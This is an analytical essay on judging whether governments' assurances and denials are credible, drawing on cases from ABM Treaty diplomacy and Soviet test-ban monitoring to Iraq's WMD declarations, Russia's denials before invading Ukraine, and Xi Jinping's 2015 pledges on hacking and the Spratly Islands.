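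The Americans presented this argument to their Soviet colleagues. According to two Americans who met him both times, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic after further informal meetings that year. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits two Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government.

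In February 1967 the British prime minister and foreign secretary asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to consider halting missile defences. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) summarises his reply from a British record. Kosygin called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. But he also said that Moscow had not made a final decision, that missile defences were very costly, and that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other's offensive weapons.

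Kosygin was no more receptive that June, when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, explained to "a bemused Kosygin" why missile defences were destabilising (National Security Archive, 2021). The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that Soviet political leaders had never before heard the relationship between offence and defence explained in detail, because nuclear doctrine belonged to the military. The London record makes this doubtful, since Kosygin had stated the argument himself four months earlier.

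Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that Kosygin would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he was proposing that. Kosygin then said the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first, so he may have been looking for reasons to delay.

Formal negotiations began in 1969. According to the PIR Center (2021), the two governments agreed only in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent missile defence treaty, along with some restrictions on offensive weapons. They signed the ABM Treaty and an agreement on offensive weapons in May 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

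### How much the scientists contributed

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that the scientists mattered. In *Unarmed forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews, he concludes that such outsiders were at times crucial because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas. Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argues that a community of American experts developed the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government and spread their ideas to the Soviet Union.

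The alternative explanation is that Moscow wanted limits for its own reasons. Its missile defence projects had gone badly, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted an arms control success. The Nixon administration was meanwhile planning its own system, Safeguard. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that Soviet leaders worried about the American programme, which gave Washington leverage.

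Rani tested Evangelista's argument one link at a time. The evidence that Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds is strong. Those scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but there is very little direct evidence of what they told them. Soviet officials started using the American argument, but they could have learned it from American officials, or repeated it only to show that they were ready to negotiate. Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. Soviet leaders had either already given up on the technology, in which case they would have signed anyway, or still had hopes for it, in which case the scientists' warnings may have been decisive.

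A disagreement between two Soviet delegates may have been the most useful evidence Americans got from Pugwash about what Moscow would do. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them. The Soviet government watched its delegates closely, so their disagreeing in front of foreigners suggested that it had not yet decided, as Kosygin had said in London. An American who heard only the scientist would have correctly expected the limits Moscow accepted in 1972, but would have misjudged Soviet policy in 1967.

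In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based defence of the United States against missiles. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, then founded a committee of Soviet scientists. According to Physics Today, he did so partly to reopen the discussion of missile defence, this time with the Soviets trying to convince the Americans.

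### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Velikhov's committee also took up nuclear testing. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but Reagan refused to join him, citing doubts about verification. From far away, a small underground explosion can be hard to tell from an earthquake. Opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviets could make a test's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call that figure exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

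At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, offered to look for Western backers. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, presented a more definite plan on 22 May 1986 at a workshop the two men organised in Moscow. He proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations beside each country's main test site. Velikhov sought his government's approval over the weekend, and on 28 May he and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed the agreement.

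The project needed official permission. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the Soviet military strongly opposed it, and to satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to turn off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the project on 9 July, the day the first station opened.

Velikhov could get this approval because he knew Gorbachev. He had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser. The Americans had been talking to Velikhov before they knew about this connection. In an interview in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel says of the Soviet scientists, "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know". If someone else had taken power in 1985, the same people might have made the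 same proposals without success.

Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks. By the end of August 1986, the American and Soviet teams had three stations running, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They began with portable recorders and seismometers on the surface. In early 1987 they added high-frequency seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise.

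High frequencies help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded an earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake dominates the record between about 1 and 3 hertz, but the test stands out as a sharp spike between about 3 and 5 hertz. The new stations could record up to 100 hertz, and could measure how quiet the ground was and how well it carried such signals. One study that Cochran cites estimated that 40 such stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if someone tried to muffle a test in a cavern. Early data from Kazakhstan fitted that study's assumptions.

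The stations also helped scientists check Washington's claim that Moscow had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on tests in a treaty signed in 1974. The rock deep under Kazakhstan absorbs less of an explosion's energy than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. By recording American tests from the stations in Kazakhstan, the scientists could measure the difference and correct for it. Cochran, who was campaigning for a test ban, reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

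After Gorbachev ended his moratorium on 26 February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before a Soviet test and sealed the equipment so that it could not record the explosion. Restarting it was slow, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. But the NRDC could tell from each shutdown that a test was coming, and Moscow had never before announced its tests.

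Seven months of open monitoring stations were therefore poor evidence that the Soviet Union had given up testing, but better evidence that it would accept foreign monitors on its territory, which it had resisted in earlier test-ban talks. This was still a limited concession, because there were no tests to observe during the moratorium and the monitors were switched off when testing resumed.

The American government was less accommodating. It told the Soviet seismologists that they could visit the planned Nevada stations only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the method it preferred for measuring explosions. The Soviet government refused to let them, so they had seven days in the United States and chose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples. Washington opposed a test ban and did not want to help the people campaigning for one. Judging intentions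 by access alone would have missed this and made Washington look like the side with something to hide.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In September 1987 Velikhov took an American group to a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington had complained about for years. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be built on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not easily guide a defence of its interior. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said, publicly and in private diplomatic channels, that it was for tracking objects in space.

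Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a member of the Central Committee's staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" it. The CIA had concluded six months earlier that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. But the Reagan administration publicly described it as a more dangerous station that could direct missile defences in battle.

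The visitors included three members of Congress, Cochran and a seismologist. They spent four hours at the site and took about 1,000 photographs. They found a shoddy building without the reinforced walls it would need to survive a nuclear attack, and the spacing of its components implied a wavelength too long for directing a battle. On their return they announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported. The State Department repeated that the radar was a violation and warned that the visit might be propaganda.

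Each side was partly right. The visitors had good evidence against the claim about battle management, but an early-warning radar with that location and direction broke the treaty however badly the Soviets had built it. The Americans had known both facts before anyone went inside. The delegation's four hours in the building helped with an engineering question but seem to have distracted it from the legal one.

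Two months later Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed a memo, which the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* reproduces. They proposed halting construction in exchange for concessions on American radars in Greenland and Britain, and offering to dismantle the equipment only as a last resort. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, since Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier.

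### Vetting and propaganda

As sceptics objected, Moscow chose the Soviet participants and used the talks for propaganda. The government decided which scientists could attend Pugwash, and one participant was a KGB agent. Von Hippel says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei* that another Soviet participant started out as a "minder" for politically naive scientists, though he became genuinely interested in the subject. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the seismic stations and also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the sites.

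These motives did not spoil the measurements, because propaganda could not change how granite carries a 30-hertz wave. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the American seismologists said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific reasons, but that the experiments could still be valuable. The photographs from Krasnoyarsk were accurate too, but the delegation's verdict on the treaty was a propaganda success for Moscow, and Shevardnadze later cited the visit when he asked Shultz to let Soviet experts see American radars.

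The Soviet government opened sites for propaganda, but it refused to open the laser station at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, even though a visit would have supported its own claim about the site. The Pentagon said that lasers there could attack satellites, and Soviet officials replied that the lasers only tracked them. In February 1987 Velikhov, in *Reference note*, proposed inviting American scientists and journalists to see that the Pentagon was wrong. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that the visitors would notice how old the equipment was.

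Velikhov finally took an American group there in July 1989. Von Hippel saw lasers like those that Western factories could buy, and the operators said they had never managed to detect a reflection from a satellite. So the Soviet denial had been true, at least about weapons, and by refusing to let anyone check it the Soviets had hidden only how backward their technology was. But the denial covered only existing equipment. The commander of Soviet air defences had opposed the visit in 1987 on the separate ground that it would let the Americans guess at future plans.

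## Denials before the wars in Iraq and Ukraine

The Soviet Union told the truth about the lasers at Sary Shagan but for years refused to let anyone check. Iraq did much the same with its weapons. In December 2002 it truthfully declared that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the United States and Britain did not believe it and invaded in March 2003. In the winter of 2021–2022 Russia falsely said that it had no plans to attack Ukraine, and several European governments, many experts and Ukraine's president thought a full-scale invasion unlikely until shortly before it began.

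### Iraq's declaration

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons under inspectors' supervision. Iraq handed over part of its arsenal and hid the rest, including about two-thirds of its working missiles and more than half of its chemical munitions. In March 1992 it admitted hiding weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. That was mostly true, but no inspector had watched, so Iraq could not prove it. Until 1995 it also denied having had a biological weapons programme.

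The inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in November 2002, after the Security Council demanded a complete account of Iraq's programmes. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, most of which repeated earlier documents. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said in January that they did not resolve the old questions. The US government treated the gaps as further proof of concealment.

American intelligence agencies had already judged in an estimate that October that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to explain the failure. "These assessments were all wrong," the commissioners wrote in their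 *Case Study* of Iraq. The agencies had been right about little except that some Iraqi missiles could fly farther than the UN allowed.

Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, reported in 2004 that Iraq had possessed no chemical or biological weapons in March 2003 and had not been trying to restart its nuclear programme. According to RFE/RL, he could not rule out a slim possibility that a few old weapons remained hidden. *Regime Strategic Intent* (CIA, 2004), the part of his report about Saddam Hussein's aims, concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its weapons capability in 1991 but that Saddam wanted to restore it once sanctions ended. Duelfer found no written plan for doing so. Iraq's declaration was therefore a good guide to the weapons it had, but not to what Saddam might do later.

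### Kamel, Sabri and Curveball

At least one Iraqi with direct knowledge had told foreigners years earlier that the weapons were gone. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the weapons programmes until he defected to Jordan in August 1995. The UN inspectors' record, UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, describes a three-hour meeting in Amman on 22 August at which their chief, Rolf Ekéus, and two other officials questioned him. "All weapons – biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he told them, according to the transcript quoted in Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003). He added that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles.

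After Kamel left, Baghdad released a large number of documents and admitted that it had deliberately misled the inspectors. His defection thus helped to prove that Iraq had lied about its past programmes. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both invoked Kamel when they argued for war. But Democracy Now! reported that a *Newsweek* journalist then obtained the transcript of his testimony, which showed he had said that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

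Kamel was calling for Saddam's overthrow, so he had a reason to make Iraq sound dangerous. He instead said its weapons had been destroyed, which made his account better evidence than Baghdad's denials. But he may have wanted credit for ordering the destruction, and by 2002 his information was seven years old, so it could not rule out that Iraq had since restarted its weapons programs.

In 2002 the CIA also received reports, through an intermediary, from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri. Tyler Drumheller, who then ran the agency's European operations, said in 2006 that Sabri had reported no active programme, but George Tenet, its director in 2002, said the same reporting described stocks of chemical weapons. Even if Drumheller was right, Sabri was a diplomat and may have known no more than the Soviet envoys whom Khrushchev kept uninformed in 1962.

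The agencies gave far more weight to an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence about a fleet of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all the American information about these laboratories came from him, and he had made it up. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* notes that he described them with "alarming specificity", although he was not in Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have worked on them. The CIA received his story only indirectly, according to the National Security Archive, yet Powell relied on it when he addressed the Security Council in February 2003. By then some intelligence officials seriously doubted Curveball, but nobody told Powell.

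Kamel had run the programmes, and Curveball had no comparable access. The commission found that CIA analysts gave Curveball too much weight because his stories fitted what they already believed.

### How analysts treated the denials

In December 2002, Iraq's government would have denied hiding weapons whether or not it had any. Its denial therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, and analysts were right not to be reassured by it. But some of them wrongly counted Iraqi denials as signs of guilt. Denials would be evidence of guilt only if guilty governments denied such charges more often than innocent ones, and innocent governments almost always deny them.

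This error is simple to detect. If Iraq had admitted to having weapons, analysts would rightly have become surer that it had them. If a denial also made them surer, they could have raised their estimate before Iraq answered, and its answer was not evidence for their conclusion.

The clearest example is the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called Iraq's explanation a "cover story". The commission wrote that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". After the war, the survey group concluded that Iraq's production of 81-millimetre rockets best explained the tubes.

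Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets deserved more attention than a bare denial because analysts could test it. A government with a secret centrifuge programme would have given the same explanation, but it would have been less likely to order tubes that matched its rockets exactly.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a far more advanced programme than anyone had expected. The commission accepted that, given this history, analysts could reasonably start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. Over time, however, they began to presume that it did and to demand proof that it did not. The president's daily intelligence briefings made matters worse, because successive reports on one subject seemed to confirm each other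 even when they all came from the same source.

Iraq's failure to account for its old weapons was stronger evidence against it than its denial was. A government with hidden stocks would leave gaps in its accounts, but so would one that had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept poor records. The gaps were therefore a better reason for inspections than for certainty that Iraq still had weapons.

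The inspections could have changed more minds. Blix's teams visited hundreds of sites in less than four months and found no stockpiles. Duelfer had expected to find more than he did, but PBS (2004) reported that he considered Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stocks. A government with something to hide would have risked much more by letting inspectors in than by sending the UN another 12,000 pages of documents.

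### Why Saddam left room for doubt

After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. Iraq and Iran had fought from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed chemical weapons had helped him survive that war. In an Associated Press report carried by Prairie Pundit's *Saddam's deterrence backfired* (2005), Duelfer similarly attributed the ambiguity to pride and fear of Iran, and said people in Washington had not appreciated how threatening Iran looked from Baghdad.

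Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, a review of a post-war study, describes how Saddam wanted Tehran to suspect that he had weapons of mass destruction and later wanted Washington to believe that he had none. He could not easily use an inspection to reassure Washington without also showing Tehran that it had little to fear.

This account comes from a prisoner who may have preferred to look like a strategist than like a man who had miscalculated. It also explains his conduct better than it explains his statements, because Iraq officially maintained for years that the weapons were gone. He also told party members in June 1995 that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to a captured record in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). But he may not have been sure himself. According to the study that the Middle East Forum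 reviewed, his scientists were so afraid of him that they always reported that the next wonder weapon was nearly ready.

### What Putin said before the invasion

By October 2021, American officials were seeing troop movements and other intelligence that suggested a Russian attack on Ukraine, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). CIA director William Burns said in the agency's *Aspen Security Forum Fireside Chat* (2022) that American and British intelligence had together built up a picture of "quite detailed plans" for a major new invasion. Press reports said some of the evidence came from intercepted communications, which neither government published.

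President Joe Biden sent Burns to Moscow in early November to tell the Russians what Washington knew. Burns and the American ambassador met Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser to President Vladimir Putin. According to Massicot (2023), Patrushev said nothing about the invasion and looked them in the eye. Burns took this to mean that the Russian army could do what it wanted. Burns then spoke by secure telephone to Putin, who was in Sochi. According to RealClearHistory's *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine* (2022), Putin did not try to deny the charge. He listed his grievances against the United States and said that Ukraine was not a real country. The Moscow Times' *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss 'Regional Conflicts'* (2021) reported that the Kremlin's readout mentioned only "regional conflicts" and the crisis in relations.

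A leader with no plan to invade would almost certainly have said so, so Putin's failure to deny it was stronger evidence than a denial would have been. Burns came home more worried than when he left. He later said that Putin had been leaning hard towards invading but had not yet irreversibly decided, whereas Massicot writes that the two Americans told Biden that Moscow had decided. If Burns's version is right, even knowing exactly what Putin was thinking in November would not have settled whether he would invade.

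A month later Putin did deny it. *Biden Reveals Private Warning to Putin Before Russia's Ukraine Invasion* (Parry, 2026) describes an excerpt from Biden's memoir in which Biden recalls a call on 7 December. Putin, he writes, "claimed innocence, in a way that was exasperating and unconvincing". In public, Moscow insisted it had no plans to attack while it gathered more than 100,000 troops near the border (NY1, 2022).

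The French president, Emmanuel Macron, spent more than five hours with Putin in Moscow on 7 February 2022. The next day he said Putin had told him that Russia would not be the one to escalate (PBS, *In Kyiv, Macron says Putin told him Russia won't escalate Ukraine crisis*, 2022). A French official said Putin had also promised no new military initiatives around Ukraine for the time being. Within a day, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called this "not right" (Euronews, *Kremlin denies Putin told Macron there will be no new manoeuvres*, 2022). Peskov may have wanted only to avoid the appearance of a deal with France, but his denial meant that Russia did not acknowledge the most specific assurance Macron had reportedly received.

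Putin also told Macron that Russia would have no "permanent" base or deployment in Belarus, according to TRT World's *Macron*. Russian troops were arriving there for exercises, and the promise did not rule out an invasion from Belarus, because the troops needed to stay only until 24 February, when they crossed the border and advanced on Kyiv. Burns confirmed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2023) that he had warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, about this route before the invasion. When Macron brought his news to Kyiv, Zelensky asked for concrete steps, according to DW's *Russia doesn't want to escalate Ukraine crisis, says Macron* (2022).

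*Він знав усе* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, summarises an October 2026 interview in which Zelensky said that Putin had promised European leaders the day before the attack that there would be no invasion. "He lied to them all," Zelensky said. He did not name the leaders, and he had presumably heard about these conversations from others. He also said that he himself had not expected a full-scale invasion.

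### Officials whom Putin had not told

Burns has agreed that only three or four people around Putin knew he was planning the invasion. Putin did not tell the governor of Russia's central bank, so a large part of the country's reserves was still abroad, where Western governments froze it. An economist looking for practical signs of war might have noticed those reserves and concluded that Russia was not preparing for one. But the location of the reserves reflected only what the central bank knew, so it was not a reliable index of Putin's intentions.

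Some members of Russia's Security Council, which advises the president on defence, realised only in February 2022 that Putin was preparing for full-scale war, a source close to the Kremlin told Meduza (*Former Kremlin deputy chief of staff reportedly wrote Putin letter condemning war*, 2025). At a televised meeting on 21 February, Putin asked the council's members one by one whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine. PBS's *Putin's Road to War* shows him pressing the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, for a yes or no.

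Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff, had handled negotiations over Ukraine. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the official transcript of the meeting shows him as the only person present who did not call for Russia to recognise or annex the regions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sole Putin aide to openly oppose invasion of Ukraine reportedly resigns* (2025) cites a commentator who says that Kozak also spoke for 40 minutes about the harm an invasion would do, and that the Kremlin removed the speech from the transcript. Charter 97's *NYT* (2025) summarises a *New York Times* report that he had written Putin a long memo about the likely consequences. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to separate Kozak from the war. But if they are roughly right, a foreign diplomat who spoke to him that winter would have met a senior, well-informed official who sincerely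 thought an invasion would be a disaster, and might have assumed that Putin thought so too.

Independent experts were no better able to foresee the invasion of Ukraine. Andrey Kortunov, who headed a Moscow think tank with close ties to the Foreign Ministry, said afterward that he was shocked because he had long considered such an operation implausible.

Suppose a researcher had interviewed fifty senior Russians in January 2022 and every one had sincerely said that nobody was preparing for all-out war. If only four people knew the plan, nearly all fifty would have given the same answer whether or not the plan existed. The interviews would have accurately shown opinion in Moscow but revealed almost nothing about Putin's decision. The researcher would have done better to ask whether people in such positions had known about earlier decisions in advance. They probably had not, since Putin had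 said publicly in 2015 that he made the 2014 decision to take Crimea at an all-night meeting with his security chiefs.

The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks. Some Iraqi generals believed that the weapons existed until Saddam told them otherwise shortly before the war. If one of those generals had answered an interviewer honestly in the summer of 2002, he would have supported the mistaken American estimate that Iraq still had the weapons.

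### Words and preparations

In both cases Washington discounted the denials and relied on evidence of capability, meaning weapons, equipment and troops. A Carnegie Endowment review of the Iraq war observes that intelligence agencies can assess capabilities more easily than intent. This was true of the Russian army, which commercial satellites could photograph. It was less true of Iraq, where the agencies had not seen the weapons and inferred them from tubes with an innocent use, an invented story and gaps in old accounts. The reliability of capability evidence depends on how directly the agencies observed the capability, so neither case alone shows whether such evidence is reliable in general.

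The Russian preparations also grew more specific. In late January 2022 American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the border, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Blood does not keep for long, and troops on exercise need much less of it than troops at war. On 15 February Moscow announced that some units were returning to their bases. A real withdrawal would have been a meaningful signal, but American officials said the next day that Russia had added about 7,000 troops.

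Even so, Biden writes that at first he could not convince anyone, including the Europeans, NATO and Ukraine. Among the reasons, he mentions Germany's dependence on Russian energy and Ukrainian fears for the economy. The false claims about Iraq were another reason. In *Chartbook 199*, Tooze describes the memory of 2003 as a shadow over the later events. Biden decided to declassify some of the intelligence despite the risk to its sources. In *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) point out that a warning helps only if the receiving government values and uses it.

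Most of the doubters accepted that the troops were there but disagreed about what they were for. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine would take a monstrous toll and that Russia had other options. Burns had made a similar argument in Moscow in November, telling Russian officials that 190,000 troops could not hold down a hostile country of more than 40 million people. The French were right that the plan was bad, but they assumed that Putin could see this too, when he expected to take Kyiv in less than a week.

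## Xi Jinping's 2015 assurances on hacking and the South China Sea

On 25 September 2015, China's president, Xi Jinping, gave two assurances beside President Barack Obama at the White House. He said that his government would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for Chinese firms, and that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several countries claim and where China was building artificial islands. It has been harder to agree on whether he kept these assurances than on whether Russia's denials about Ukraine were true, because events disproved those denials within weeks. Detected Chinese hacking of companies was falling when Xi spoke and kept falling into 2016. China put guns on the reefs within 15 months and later added missiles.

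### The terms

Both assurances were official declarations, but only the one on hacking was part of a negotiated agreement. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government "will conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property in order to give companies or industries a commercial advantage. The two governments also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

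These terms still allowed ordinary espionage, so each government could go on hacking the other's ministries and armed forces, and might call a stolen aircraft design military intelligence. The word "knowingly" left room for theft by hackers whom Beijing could disown. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says Xi told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people. China had also never admitted to the kind of theft the terms covered, so Xi did not have to name any unit that would stop.

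Xi said that Chinese construction in the Spratlys did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". Obama announced no agreement on the subject, and the fact sheet does not mention the islands, though it covers matters as minor as the ivory trade. *What Are China's Leaders Saying About the South China Sea?*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, points out that Xi neither explained what he meant by militarisation nor promised to stop building.

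### The fall in detected hacking

The best-known measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American cybersecurity company FireEye. The company tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It found that they had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them American, over nearly three and a half years.

FireEye published its monthly counts only as a chart, but China Digital Times (2016), MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) give figures for several months. The chart seems to count each break-in in every month it was active, since the monthly figures add up to far more than 262.

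| Month | Active break-ins | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | China Digital Times |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Early September 2015 | About 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

About nine-tenths of the decline came before Xi made his promise. FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and noticed a further dip just before his visit. Anyone who believed Xi in September 2015 would have been right about the following months, but mainly because he had promised to continue a decline already under way.

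FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mostly its customers', but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the fall in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said that year that they were seeing fewer Chinese attacks.

The hacking did not stop altogether. FireEye found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group had entered an American technology company's network in August 2015, and by March 2016 it was packaging files on navigation software, apparently to steal them. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so even this case was not clearly a breach of the agreement.

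### Did the theft continue or resume?

A clearer case came in 2017, when American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation firm Trimble. Boyusec was nominally private but seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The prosecutors said the Trimble technology had no military applications, which made the theft hard to defend as national security espionage.

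In March 2018 a US trade investigation concluded that China was continuing its policy of hacking American firms for trade secrets. But The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* notes that most of the thefts the investigation detailed had happened before the 2015 agreement. The second part of the article found fairly limited public evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms. In November 2018 the South China Morning Post reported remarks by Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, who said that China was by then "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.

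*A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, describes a three-year pause followed by a return to theft. "Pause" may be too strong a word. In July 2021 the US Justice Department charged three officers of the Ministry of State Security's Hainan branch and a hacker over a campaign that it said ran from 2011 to 2018 and largely sought information of economic value to Chinese companies. If the charges are accurate, at least one part of the Chinese state kept up this hacking after Xi's 2015 assurance.

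The accusations have continued. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) reports that the ministry conducts most of China's cyberespionage worldwide and that its targets include economic information. In October 2023 the security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly accused China of stealing intellectual property on an unprecedented scale, through hacking and other means. Martin's *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, written around the agreement's tenth anniversary, argues that China's new attack capabilities have changed the cyber threat to Western countries more than any other development in over ten years. That judgement concerns Chinese hacking in general, so it does not show how much is commercial.

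### Sanctions, army reform or better hiding

The threat of sanctions best explains Xi's promise. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. That August his national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited China and privately threatened at least 25 Chinese companies with sanctions, according to a news report reposted in Cybersecurity Caucus' *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015). Xi then sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington. After an all-night meeting the two sides reached what Fortune (2015) described as "substantial agreement", and the White House held the sanctions back.

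The sanctions threat may also explain the extra dip that summer, but it came too late to explain a decline that began in 2014. That date better fits an earlier form of American pressure, the Justice Department's May 2014 charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for stealing trade secrets. These were the first such charges it had brought against a foreign state's personnel.

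Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. He was fighting corruption in the army and wanted soldiers to concentrate on preparing for war, but some of the hackers appear to have been working for companies on the side. According to the 2014 charges, a state-owned firm had hired the officers' unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". He thought the change was a huge loss for some companies and army units, but not for China as a whole.

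The anti-corruption campaign fits the timing of the decline in hacking better than the formal reorganisation does. Xi had been pursuing corrupt officials since early 2013, but he did not create the Strategic Support Force, which brought most of the army's hackers under one command, until 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

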